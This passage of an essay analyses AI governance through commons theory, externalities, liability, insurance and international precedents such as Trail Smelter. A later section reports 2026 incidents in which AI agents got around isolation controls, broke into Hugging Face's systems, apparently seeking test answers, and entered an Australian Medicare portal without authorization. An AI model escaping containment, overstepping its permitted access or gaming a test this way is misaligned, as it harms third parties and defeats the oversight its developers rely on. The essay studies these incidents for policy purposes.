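The biologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". He imagined a pasture open to all. Like the boat owners, each herder gains by taking more, so they all keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Until the 1980s, many scholars concluded from Hardin and from economists with similar theories that users could not organize themselves, so they recommended that governments either take control of such resources or privatize them.

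Elinor Ostrom replied that users often do organize themselves. The two boat owners may meet every day, see each other's catches and change their rules when the rules stop working. A committee that the US National Research Council set up in 1983 had already concluded that scholars were mistaking complicated local arrangements for chaos. Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University collected case studies of such arrangements and looked for the rules that made them last. They found no specific rule that all the long-lived systems shared, so in *Governing the Commons* she proposed eight more general design principles. The principles are meant to explain when users can trust one another enough to limit their own use.

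In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) rated 91 later studies from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33 and the detailed case studies 3.85. Much of the criticism therefore came from argument rather than fieldwork. They also coded 77 cases, after splitting three of the principles in two. A case counts in favour of a principle if the condition was present and management succeeded, or absent and management failed. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so the totals differ between principles.

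| Principle | Condition | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries | It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| | It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 29 | 13 |
| 2. Fit | Limits on use suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| | Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Collective choice | Most people under the rules can help to change them | 36 | 13 |
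| 4. Monitoring | Monitors check the resource and its users | 50 | 13 |
| | The monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on how serious the violation is | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| 7. Right to organize | Outside governments let users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Nesting | Small governing bodies work within larger ones | 34 | 17 |

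Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it, and all except nesting were significantly associated with success at the 5% level. The strongest result concerned who the monitors answer to. For example, the users of one forest in Nepal hired, paid and supervised two guards. In another Nepali forest, the local authorities paid the guards, the users had no part in supervising them, and people began to take too much timber. But the authorities there had also banned all harvesting, even of the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference mattered more.

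These are associations, and some of the causation may run the other way. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards when their forest is already degraded. Mitchell warns about this kind of endogeneity. The principles also do not guarantee success, since 13 of the 20 failed cases with information on nesting had nested institutions.

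The evidence also comes entirely from communities, most of which managed forests, fisheries, pastures or irrigation systems. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett distinguishes an international commons from a local one by the lack of an enforcer above states. Even communities that govern themselves may depend on an outside enforcer. The irrigation communities of northern New Mexico, for example, have long taken disputes with one another to outside courts, and they still share water under court-approved agreements more than a century old.

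### Does one actor's use leave less for others?

Ostrom's principles are relevant to AI only where something can be depleted. Copying does not deplete existing openly available training data, even though developers take huge amounts of it from websites they do not own, because the copied pages stay where they were. As *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) recounts, economists established long ago that information is expensive to produce and costs almost nothing to copy. The difficulty is a problem of collective goods, which *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as free riding, since taking the data costs nothing while providing it remains expensive.

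The supply of new data is more vulnerable. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) argues that AI could weaken people's reasons to add to the digital commons, which is humanity's intellectual and cultural work in digital form, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and open-source software. People who get an answer from a language model don't need to visit the page it came from, so sites such as Stack Exchange lose advertising revenue. Artists may lose commissions to models trained on their own pictures. People who feel that a company has stolen their work may also stop sharing it. If contributors write 60 useful pages a month instead of 100, later developers will have less to train on, although no developer has used up the missing 40. This loss is better called an externality than depletion, because developers are harming contributors and, through them, everyone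 who reads the site.

Chan and colleagues propose a national public data trust that would collect training data, license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and use some of the money to support artists and other contributors. This remedy fits this diagnosis better than a catch limit would, because it would pay for new work instead of rationing copies of old work. Their case rests mainly on how AI companies make money, not on measurements of how much people contribute.

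Exclusive control of data is a separate problem from depletion. Kouper, Jolley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collective Action and Public Participation in AI* that knowledge resources are vulnerable to enclosure, in which someone restricts access to what used to be open. If one developer buys the sole right to an archive, other developers have less to work with, but the archive itself loses nothing. Rules on access would let them use it again, whereas such rules could not bring back fish that have already been caught.

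The reliability of online information also fails the test, because reading an accurate page does not make it less accurate. The damage comes from what people publish. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI charged about $2 in March 2023 for 750,000 words from the model behind ChatGPT. At that price, anyone can fill a forum with plausible falsehoods. This is pollution, and so an externality. Hardin treated pollution as a commons in reverse, where people put something in instead of taking something out. His version works if the capacity to absorb waste is limited. It is limited online, because an hour that a moderator spends removing one group's fake posts is not available for removing another's. Moderators' time therefore passes the test, and limiting how fast customers can query a model, as Chan and colleagues suggest, works much like a catch limit. But most of the people who suffer from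 unreliable information publish very little of it, whereas the boat owners both caused and suffered the decline in their catch.

Public trust in AI is a common-pool resource only in a metaphorical sense. If one developer rushes out a product that injures people, careful developers may lose customers too. As in overfishing, the first developer keeps the profit from being early but shares the loss of trust with the rest of the industry. Yet a reliable product adds to trust each time somebody uses it. Trust is reduced by misconduct, so an industry that wants to protect its reputation needs standards of conduct rather than quotas on use. More trust is not always better, either. If people trust unsafe systems, losing some of that trust protects them.

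The time left to prepare defences passes the test most clearly. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) warns of a tragedy of the commons that would threaten humanity's collective capacity to adapt to rapid technological change. That capacity is hard to define, but time is a measurable part of it. Suppose software companies need a year to repair flaws that a coming AI model will be able to exploit. If the developer releases the model after eight months instead of twelve, everyone who was preparing loses four months. They cannot recover that time, and without some rule nobody can stop the developer from releasing the model early.

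Time still differs from fish in two ways that affect the design of a limit. Every boat's catch adds to the total, but only the earliest release sets the deadline. If a second developer brings its release forward from eleven months to nine, the software companies lose no more time unless this pressures the leader to hurry. A limit must therefore bind whoever is ahead and can ignore developers who are far behind. Fish also breed, so a fishery can allow the same catch every year, but an agreement between developers can only slow the rate at which they use up time, because lost time isn't replaced.

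### Two works that use the commons frame

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models why AI researchers might ignore ethical guidelines. A population of 100 researchers works in groups of equal size, from 1 to 20 members. Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1. Cooperators follow a guideline and give up a fraction c of their endowment, while defectors ignore it and give up nothing. If enough members of a group cooperate, everyone in the group keeps what they have left. Otherwise, with probability r, they all lose a fraction m of their endowment.

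Take a group of four that needs two cooperators, with a cost of 0.1 and an expected loss, r times m, of 0.5.

| Other members who cooperate | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| One | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Two or three | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A researcher gains by cooperating only if doing so tips the group over the threshold. The researchers learn by imitation. The model repeatedly picks two at random, and the more the first has outperformed the second, the more likely the second is to copy the first.

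In the simulations, cooperation did better when it required less sacrifice, when the expected loss was larger and when groups were smaller. It also generally did better when a group needed fewer cooperators. Group size had a surprisingly large effect. One person often decides the outcome in a small group but almost never does in a large one, where defecting usually only spares that person the sacrifice. LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that agreements should start in small, independent groups such as single laboratories, stay voluntary, require little sacrifice and make few demands at once. They also want people to assess the risks accurately, because cooperation in the model depends on the risk that researchers perceive. They offer these conclusions as hypotheses to combine with evidence.

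Despite the title, the model describes a collective-goods problem, not a common pool. The researchers contribute towards a threshold, as Barrett and Dannenberg's students did, and nobody's use leaves less for anyone else. The advice about small groups also assumes that a group that fails harms only its own members. That assumption suits AI badly, because a laboratory that follows every guideline can still suffer from another laboratory's accident. Dividing developers into small groups would not make any one group's restraint more decisive against a danger that reaches everyone. The model also leaves out the cheating that makes commons hard to manage, because it assumes that people who say they will cooperate do so.

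*In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an article by Olajide Olugbade in *Global Public Policy and Governance*, applies Ostrom's principles to the United States, China and the European Union. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the article by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, nobody can exclude any of the three from trying to shape AI worldwide. But if one comes to dominate, the others cannot dominate too, so influence over AI is rival. Global AI governance would then have both properties of a common-pool resource. The recommended design is polycentric, with several governing bodies at different levels that operate independently but interact. These bodies would have clear rules on who takes part, monitoring, graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes, while international organizations would supply trustworthy information.

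Dominance is rival in the way that first place in a race is, because one party can gain it only if another loses it. When the two boats fish less, their combined earnings rise from 32 to 36, and they can share the difference. If the United States gives up some of its influence, China or the European Union gains it, which leaves no surplus to share. The three could still benefit from competing less, for example by avoiding the shortcuts on safety that OwnYourAI lists among the risks, but they would then be protecting safety, not the influence they compete for. The central recommendation also relies on nesting, the principle with the weakest support in Cox and colleagues' review. A polycentric design may still be sensible for a political reason that does not depend on there being a commons. Governments that would refuse to join a single central body might accept several smaller ones.

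### Few users, much secrecy and no clear boundary

If preparation time is the most convincing common-pool resource, its users are the few developers able to release a dangerous model first and the governments that host them. These users are more powerful and far more secretive than the farmers of any village, and the resource has no physical boundary.

The missing boundary matters less than it might seem, because Cox and colleagues' review found much stronger support for clear limits on who may use a resource than for clear limits on the resource itself. Some herders in the Sahel manage with overlapping grazing zones and negotiate access as they go, but they know who the other herders are. A limit on AI releases would likewise need a current list of the developers it covers. A country cannot protect its own share of the time with a border, because a model released in one country can shorten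 the time available in all of them. Barrett describes how Iceland kept foreign boats out by extending its fishing claim from 3 miles to 200 between 1930 and 1975, but he adds that such zones do not help where fish disperse evenly across a shared sea.

The rule that benefits should match contributions applies well to AI. Farmers in one Andean irrigation system contribute to its upkeep in proportion to the land they irrigate. AI developers could pay for defences in proportion to their revenue or the computing power they use. There are few enough developers that the bargaining would at least be manageable.

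Secrecy makes monitoring much harder. In some Peruvian irrigation systems, farmers water one section of land at a time, so everybody can see who is taking water and checking takes almost no effort. Nobody outside a data centre can watch a model in training, and inspectors would need a right of entry that developers and their governments have reasons to refuse. AI also changes whom the monitors should answer to. In a village, the users are the people who lose when the resource declines, so monitors who answer to them have a reason to be strict. If time runs out before defences are ready, hospitals and power companies may lose more than the developers do. Monitors who answered only to developers would follow the wording of the best-supported principle, but they would have less reason to be strict.

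Graduated sanctions suit small, reversible violations, such as a late safety report, but are poorly suited to the release of a dangerous model, because a mild first penalty would come after the harm. They also require someone who can impose them. A village can fine a farmer and, if necessary, turn to a court, but no court can compel a great power, so disputes between the states that host developers would be hard to settle.

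Powerful users could easily satisfy the principles on self-government because they already have the means to write their own rules. Some of Ostrom's critics worry that local elites take over collective decisions that are formally open to everyone, and an elite would control a forum of frontier developers from the start. Self-government works in a fishing village because most of the people the rules affect belong to the group that makes them. Most people AI could harm are not developers, so they would have no say if a government let developers make their own rules, as the seventh principle recommends.

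## Transboundary externalities and harm to other countries

The boat owners who overfished their bay suffered from their own overfishing, so each had something to gain from a limit that applied to both of them. But a developer whose AI system damages computers abroad may lose nothing from the damage. The victims cannot vote for the government that regulates the developer, and they may find it hard to sue.

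### Harm in two directions or one

Suppose two countries each host a developer that can save 8 by skipping containment, the measures that keep an AI system inside the computers assigned to it. Skipping containment causes expected damage of 20 in the other country, and we assume for simplicity that containment removes the danger entirely. If neither country requires containment, each saves 8 but suffers 20, so each ends up 12 worse off than if both had required it. Each can therefore offer to require containment for as long as the other does. The offer is credible because a country that feels cheated can drop its own requirement, which saves it 8 and causes expected damage of 20 in the other country.

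Now suppose that only the first country hosts a developer. That country saves 8 by allowing uncontained work, and the second loses 20. The second country cannot reciprocate by threatening to stop containing its own AI systems, because it has none that could do comparable damage. It has to offer money or favours instead, or threaten the first country over something unrelated, such as trade.

*Intergovernmental Institutions*, by Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, reports that states in environmental negotiations agree more easily when all of them both cause and suffer the harm than when upstream states cause it and downstream states suffer it. Where agreeing to mutual restraint would not work, a treaty can rely on payments or coercion instead. Under a 1911 treaty, for example, Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop hunting fur seals.

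AI can cause both mutual and one-way harm between countries. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe dominate development, while the consequences will be global. They suggest that a level playing field could be in everybody's interest, because states with weaker rules might otherwise gain a competitive edge and set off a race to the bottom. This reasoning applies better to the United States and China, each of which could suffer from the other's accidents, than to the United States and Australia. Strict American rules would protect Australians but burden American developers, and Australia has no frontier developer to restrain in return.

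### Taxes, payments, liability and duties of care

Economists and lawyers have proposed four main ways to make people take account of the harm they do to others. All four would work in the one-way example if there were no obstacles, but each faces a different obstacle when the harm crosses a border.

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that a government can correct an externality with a tax equal to the damage. A tax of 20 on uncontained work would lead the developer to spend 8 on containment instead. But the developer's own government would have to levy the tax, imposing a cost of 8 at home to spare foreigners a loss of 20. The victims' government can charge the developer only for something that government controls, such as access to its market. The European Union's AI Act relies on similar control over market access to bind foreign companies that sell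 AI in Europe.

Ronald Coase replied in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that the parties can solve the problem without a tax if their rights are clear and bargaining costs them nothing. If the developer has the right to skip containment, the victims can offer it any sum between the 8 that containment costs it and the 20 they would otherwise lose. At 14, both sides are 6 better off. If the victims have the right to be safe, the developer would have to pay them at least 20 to skip containment, but skipping it would save only 8. The developer contains its systems in both cases, and the assignment of rights affects only who pays.

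Bargaining is rarely easy, however. If ten countries each stand to lose 2, none of them will pay 8 alone. At least five would have to share the cost for each to come out ahead, but each would prefer that the others pay, as with funding for safety research. Payments can also give a company a reason to look dangerous, if it learns that foreigners will pay it to be careful.

Liability makes the developer compensate its victims after the harm. A developer that expects to pay the full 20 will spend 8 on containment, and no regulator needs to know what containment costs or how it works. But somebody must trace the harm to the developer, and a court must have jurisdiction over the developer. If the victims could prove their case only one time in three, the developer would expect to pay only 6.7 and would skip containment. In this example, liability deters the developer only if the victims succeed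 more than 40% of the time.

Under a prior duty of care, developers must have containment in place before anything goes wrong, and they are punished for neglecting it even if no harm follows. Victims therefore do not have to prove a loss. But an authority has to decide what containment is adequate and check that developers have it, and that authority normally belongs to the country where the developer works.

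### When the damage exceeds what the developer owns

So far the example has assumed that the developer could always pay the 20. Suppose instead that the 20 represents a 2% chance of a loss of 1,000, and that the developer has assets of only 100. The expected damage is still 20, but if the disaster happens, the developer pays 100 and goes bankrupt, so its expected liability is only 2% of 100, or 2. Skipping containment now saves it a net 8, so it does. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because any damages a court awards beyond its assets have no effect on it.

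| Arrangement | Expected cost of skipping containment | Does the developer spend 8 on containment? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, and the developer can pay everything | 20 | Yes |
| Liability, with assets of 100 | 2 | No |
| Compulsory insurance for the full 1,000 | 20 | Yes |
| Fine of 100, with a 10% chance of inspection | 10 | Yes |

Compulsory insurance works in the example because the insurer has to cover the part of the loss that the developer cannot. An insurer that can check for containment would charge a developer about 20 without it and almost nothing with it. Cover below 1,000 can still change the decision, provided victims could collect more than 400 in total, since 2% of 400 is 8. If the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, it has to charge them all the same, and the incentive disappears. Developers therefore still need to be monitored, but the insurer does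 the monitoring. Treaties already require insurance for nuclear power plants and oil tankers, but they generally allow a cap on liability, partly because insurers will not accept unlimited risk.

A rule set in advance also avoids the problem, because inspectors can find missing containment on any day, while the catastrophe happens only 2% of the time. A government can therefore deter the developer with a fine the developer can afford, as long as the chance of an inspection is above 8%. A Pigouvian tax on uncontained work has the same advantage, but the government would have to estimate the risk correctly. If it believed the chance of disaster was 0.5% instead of 2%, it would set the tax at 5, and the developer would pay it and continue working without containment.

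The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation where companies know more about the risks than regulators do. He argued that regulation works better where companies could not pay for the harm or might escape being sued. Frontier AI developers know their own systems best but could cause more damage than they could pay for, so both arguments apply. This favours a combination in which regulators set minimum precautions and liability gives developers a reason to do more.

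### Weil's punitive damages

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, notes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios so catastrophic that nobody could compensate the victims. It therefore proposes that courts make developers pay for those scenarios early, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm whose damages the developer can afford. Weil's earlier research was mainly on climate change law, where externalities are also the central problem (AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024).

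In a variation on the example, suppose that skipping containment has a 50% chance of causing a minor incident that costs outsiders 5 and a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs them 1,000, and otherwise does no harm. The total expected damage is 22.5. Under ordinary liability, a developer with assets of 100 expects to pay 2.5 for minor incidents and 2 for the catastrophe, which is less than the 8 it saves by skipping containment. It cannot pay the other 900 of the catastrophe's damage, so an expected 18 goes unpaid. If courts add 36 to the damages for each minor incident, the developer expects to pay another 18. It then faces the full 22.5 and chooses containment.

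Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarizes a later version of the framework, which adds compulsory insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities and keeps punitive damages for the risks that insurers cannot cover.

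The most serious objection is that developers might learn to prevent the small incidents without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose a developer could spend 3 on a filter that stops minor incidents but leaves the catastrophe as likely as before. It would expect to pay 5 in total, 3 for the filter and 2 for the catastrophe, which is less than the 8 that containment costs. Punitive damages would then have eliminated the incidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In the discussion of his summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts this objection and replies that the damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is correlated with the catastrophic risk, so that developers pay most for incidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This correction is right in principle, but it requires courts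 to judge a relationship on which AI researchers themselves disagree.

The proposal also depends on small incidents being frequent enough. If they happened only 5% of the time, the developer's expected liability would be only 7, even if courts took everything it owned after each one. If they happened 10% of the time, Weil's formula would set punitive damages at 180, which is more than the developer has and 36 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Courts in some countries, including Germany and Japan, have also refused to enforce punitive awards made abroad.

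Other critics accept the reasoning but give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung consider tort law, under which people sue for harm, mostly useful for filling gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the core problem that developers impose risks on others. The two positions are fairly evenly matched for harm within one country, but the case for regulation first is stronger for harm abroad, because foreign victims have more trouble finding a court that will hear their case and collecting what it awards.

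### Three precedents

The best-known precedent for dealing with one-way harm between states concerns a smelter at Trail, British Columbia. Its sulphur dioxide fumes drifted south from Canada and damaged crops and timber in the US state of Washington. The company tried to buy the right to pollute the affected land, much as Coase would later suggest, but Washington's constitution barred foreigners from owning land there. The two governments then took over the dispute. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and in 1938 an arbitral tribunal awarded the United States another $78,000 for later damage. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may let fumes from its territory seriously injure another, provided there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also set limits on the smelter's emissions that varied with the weather and the season.

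The tribunal thus used both liability and prior rules. But Trail Smelter was a favourable case, because Canada had consented to the arbitration, everyone knew where the fumes came from, and the sums were small. The two countries also share a long border with industry on both sides, so Canada could expect to benefit from the same rule some day. A country that hosts a frontier developer may have less reason to expect that benefit.

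The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, developed the duty to prevent cross-border harm in 19 articles that it adopted in 2001. They cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another country, and that risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm. The 2% chance of losing 1,000 fits this description. The state where the activity takes place must require prior authorization for it, have the risk assessed, notify the states likely to be affected and consult them about prevention. It must also warn them of an emergency without delay. The duty is one of diligence, so a state that has taken all appropriate measures does not breach it if an accident still happens.

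The articles are less useful for AI because governments have never turned them into a treaty and because they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. They might cover an AI system that shut down a foreign power grid, though no court has decided this, but they probably would not cover the theft of a database.

The Rhine chlorides agreement took the opposite approach to responsibility. In 1976, France agreed to reduce the salt that its potash mines in Alsace discharged into the river by injecting part of it underground. The four countries in the agreement divided the initial cost of 132 million francs as follows.

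| Country | Share of the cost |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | 34% |
| France | 30% |
| West Germany | 30% |
| Switzerland | 6% |

The Netherlands, the main victim, paid the largest share. Switzerland also contributed, although it lies upstream of the mines. As Coase would predict, the victims preferred paying to enduring the pollution. But payment did not bring quick results. People in Alsace feared for their groundwater and opposed the injections, and France did not ratify the agreement until 1985. A 1991 protocol replaced injection with temporary storage on land, to keep salt out of the river when concentrations were high. The Netherlands and France later disagreed about how much unspent money France should return. The tribunal that settled the accounts in 2004 declined to treat the polluter-pays principle as part of general international law.

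Paying the upstream party makes most sense when the harm is steady, the parties are few and the payer can measure the result. Dutch officials could test the Rhine for salt. A foreign government that paid an AI developer for containment would have no similar way to measure an accident that has not happened yet, so it would have to take the developer's word that the containment worked. Payment would also look strange to most voters when the developer is far richer than many of its possible victims.

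### The Hugging Face breach

This subject is no longer purely hypothetical. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision) accessed outside computers without authorization and without any human telling them to.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, with their usual safeguards reduced for the test. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that they were apparently looking for the answers to the test. They obtained some private data, and Hugging Face's security team had to stop the intrusion and reconstruct what had happened. The agents also used four accounts on four other services.

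OpenAI bore part of the harm. The agents had also broken into its research systems, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company delayed some of its most advanced training runs as a result. A developer therefore has some incentive to invest in containment, but that incentive reflects only its own losses. The losses to Hugging Face and the other account owners are the externality.

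OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so the breach was not strictly transboundary, but it shows how one-way harm works when the victim can sue in its own country. OpenAI helped Hugging Face with its investigation and gave it special access to models for cyber defence, but its July statement offered no compensation. Hugging Face could in principle have sued without relying on strict liability, because OpenAI's own technical report contains evidence of carelessness. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one internal team saw agents use the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant.

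The breach also shows the risk of relying only on rules set in advance. OpenAI believed its tests ran in a highly isolated environment, and those tests might have satisfied a law that required only isolation. A useful duty of care would have to cover what happens after isolation fails, including who watches the agents and who has the authority to stop them.

Outsiders know as much as they do partly because OpenAI cooperated. It asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, and they published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited their work to events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and June. An investigator with legal powers, such as the tribunal in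 the Trail Smelter case, could choose the period to study instead of leaving that choice to the party that caused the harm.

### The Medicare portal

The second incident did cross a border. In June, OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it got into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

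Emails and messages that the Australian government released in November show how slowly the news travelled. The Medicare dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's own account.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11 July | 19 June |
| First to notice | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
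| OpenAI had identified the incident | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 or 21 July | 10 September |
| Time from break-in to notice | 9 or 10 days | 83 days |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it was reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. It then waited another four weeks before emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Australia was therefore responsible for some of the delay, but much less of it than OpenAI.

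At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had since learned that it was better to give partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. According to the article, the agents had reached at least five federal and state government websites, though other reports give lower numbers. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations around the world about similar incidents.

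Kwon's admission matters more than the damage, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called minor. In the earlier example, liability stopped working once the victims' chance of success fell below 40%. That chance can be close to zero when victims learn of a breach only if the developer tells them. Unlike the Trail farmers, who could see their damaged crops, Services Australia had no visible sign of harm.

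Kwon also suggested that Australian organizations should spend more on protecting their websites. Coase would have taken the suggestion seriously, since victims may sometimes be able to avoid a harm more cheaply than the party that causes it, though probably not in this case. If each of 100 organizations could have protected itself at a cost of 1, they would have spent 100 to avoid a harm that the developer could have prevented for 8. The organizations still have a reason to improve their defences, because criminals will use AI agents to attack them on purpose. Australia has already accepted part of this cost. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that in late September the government ordered its departments to review the security of outdated computer systems.

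### Remedies after the breach

Australia got an apology, a description of the flaw and a promise of faster notice in future. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI had broken no current law and would probably face no consequences. It also reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has tested whether OpenAI broke the law.

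On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. The government plans a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose large penalties, and officials will consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI system. Such an offence would address a gap in the law, because many crimes require intent and a company may never have meant its agent to break into anything. Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery, and a company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures to prevent the crime. A similar offence for AI would amount to a duty of care with criminal penalties.

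These are still plans, and the government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The review asks it to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so other countries whose systems have the same weaknesses cannot learn from them.

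Reporting duties and liability can also work against each other. Suppose that skipping containment is certain to cause an incident that costs its victim 20, and that the victim has a one in ten chance of discovering it unaided. A developer that reports the incident pays 20, and one that conceals it expects to pay 2. To make reporting less expensive than concealment, the government would need to fine concealment more than 180, which a developer with assets of 100 could not pay. If a prompt report reduced the bill from 20 to 9, a fine of just over 70 would be enough, and a developer that skipped containment to save 8 would still lose money. But if a report reduced the bill to 5, developers would save money by skipping containment and reporting every incident on time. Australia intends to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. The example supports that plan if the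 protection is limited.

Australia directed its response at OpenAI and its own laws rather than at the US government. It could do so because OpenAI sent a senior executive to apologize and wants to do business in Australia, which gave the government some leverage. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that Australia also wants American AI companies to invest there, which gives it a reason not to press too hard. A small, poor country would have less to offer or withhold. If a developer had no customers or assets in the victim's country, that country's laws would achieve little without help from the developer's own government.

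An international agreement could supply that help. On 30 November, after an attack on a British ministry that he said AI tools had enabled, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an agreement that would make developers report incidents quickly and let independent experts monitor them. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that he hopes to reach a global "compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. Countries that host developers may accept a duty to report more readily than a duty to pay, because it costs them less. OpenAI has said that it would support mandatory reporting. Victims would also need notice first, since they cannot claim compensation, or even repair the flaw, until they know that something has happened.

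## Value conflicts and disagreement about ends

OpenAI and the Australian government disagreed about how quickly a developer should report a breach, but both regarded the breach as a harm. In some disputes about AI, the parties don't agree on what counts as a harm. One government may want AI models to answer every political question while another wants them to refuse some, and neither is making a mistake that an expert could correct. Funding, inspections and liability are of little use until governments agree on what they should achieve.

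### Four kinds of conflict

Rittberger and Zürn (1989), in *Towards Regulated Anarchy in East-West Relations*, asked why the communist and capitalist blocs cooperated on some subjects during the Cold War but not on others. They sorted conflicts by what the parties disagreed about. In a conflict over values, the parties disagree about whether something is right. In a conflict over means, they want the same result but disagree about how to reach it. Parties can also come into conflict because they want the same scarce good, which they may value for itself or by comparison with what others have. People usually value food for itself, so a country with enough grain loses nothing when its neighbour has more. They usually value weapons by comparison, because an arsenal gives an advantage only if the rival's is smaller.

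*Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger 1996) describes this school's ranking of how easily states should be able to form a regime. It should be easiest for goods that each state values regardless of how much others have, and moderately easy when states disagree only about means. It should be hardest when states disagree about values or compete for goods that matter to them only in relation to how much others have. Mitchell lists this typology among the competing descriptions of problem structure.

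Value conflicts are hard to regulate partly because retaliation doesn't work in them. Rittberger and Zürn give the example of foreign journalists. If the Soviet Union restricted American reporters, the United States could not easily respond by restricting Soviet ones, because it believed in a free press. Even if it had, the Soviet government would have had no reason to reconsider. Retaliation works better between two states that share a lake, because both dislike pollution.

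### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Goods that states value by comparison raise the problem of relative gains, meaning gains measured against a rival's. Hasenclever and colleagues explain that one school of international relations assumes states care only about their own gains, while realism assumes they also care about who gains more. Rittberger and Zürn take a position between the two with their typology, in which whether states care about relative gains depends on the good.

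Suppose an agreement to share AI technology would give country A a gain of 6 and country B a gain of 4. If B cares only about its own gain, it signs. But if B subtracts from its own gain three times the amount by which A's is larger, the agreement is worth 4 − 3 × 2 = −2 to B, and it refuses. A can solve this by giving B 1, so that each country gains 5.

A payment cannot help if both countries care only about the gap between them. Under the original terms, A is 2 ahead and B is 2 behind. An equal split leaves both at zero, the same as without an agreement, and any other split makes one of them worse off. Few governments are likely to be this extreme about AI, since they also want the medicines and economic growth it may bring. But the more they treat it as a contest for military dominance, the closer they come to having no terms that would suit both.

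### The East-West cases

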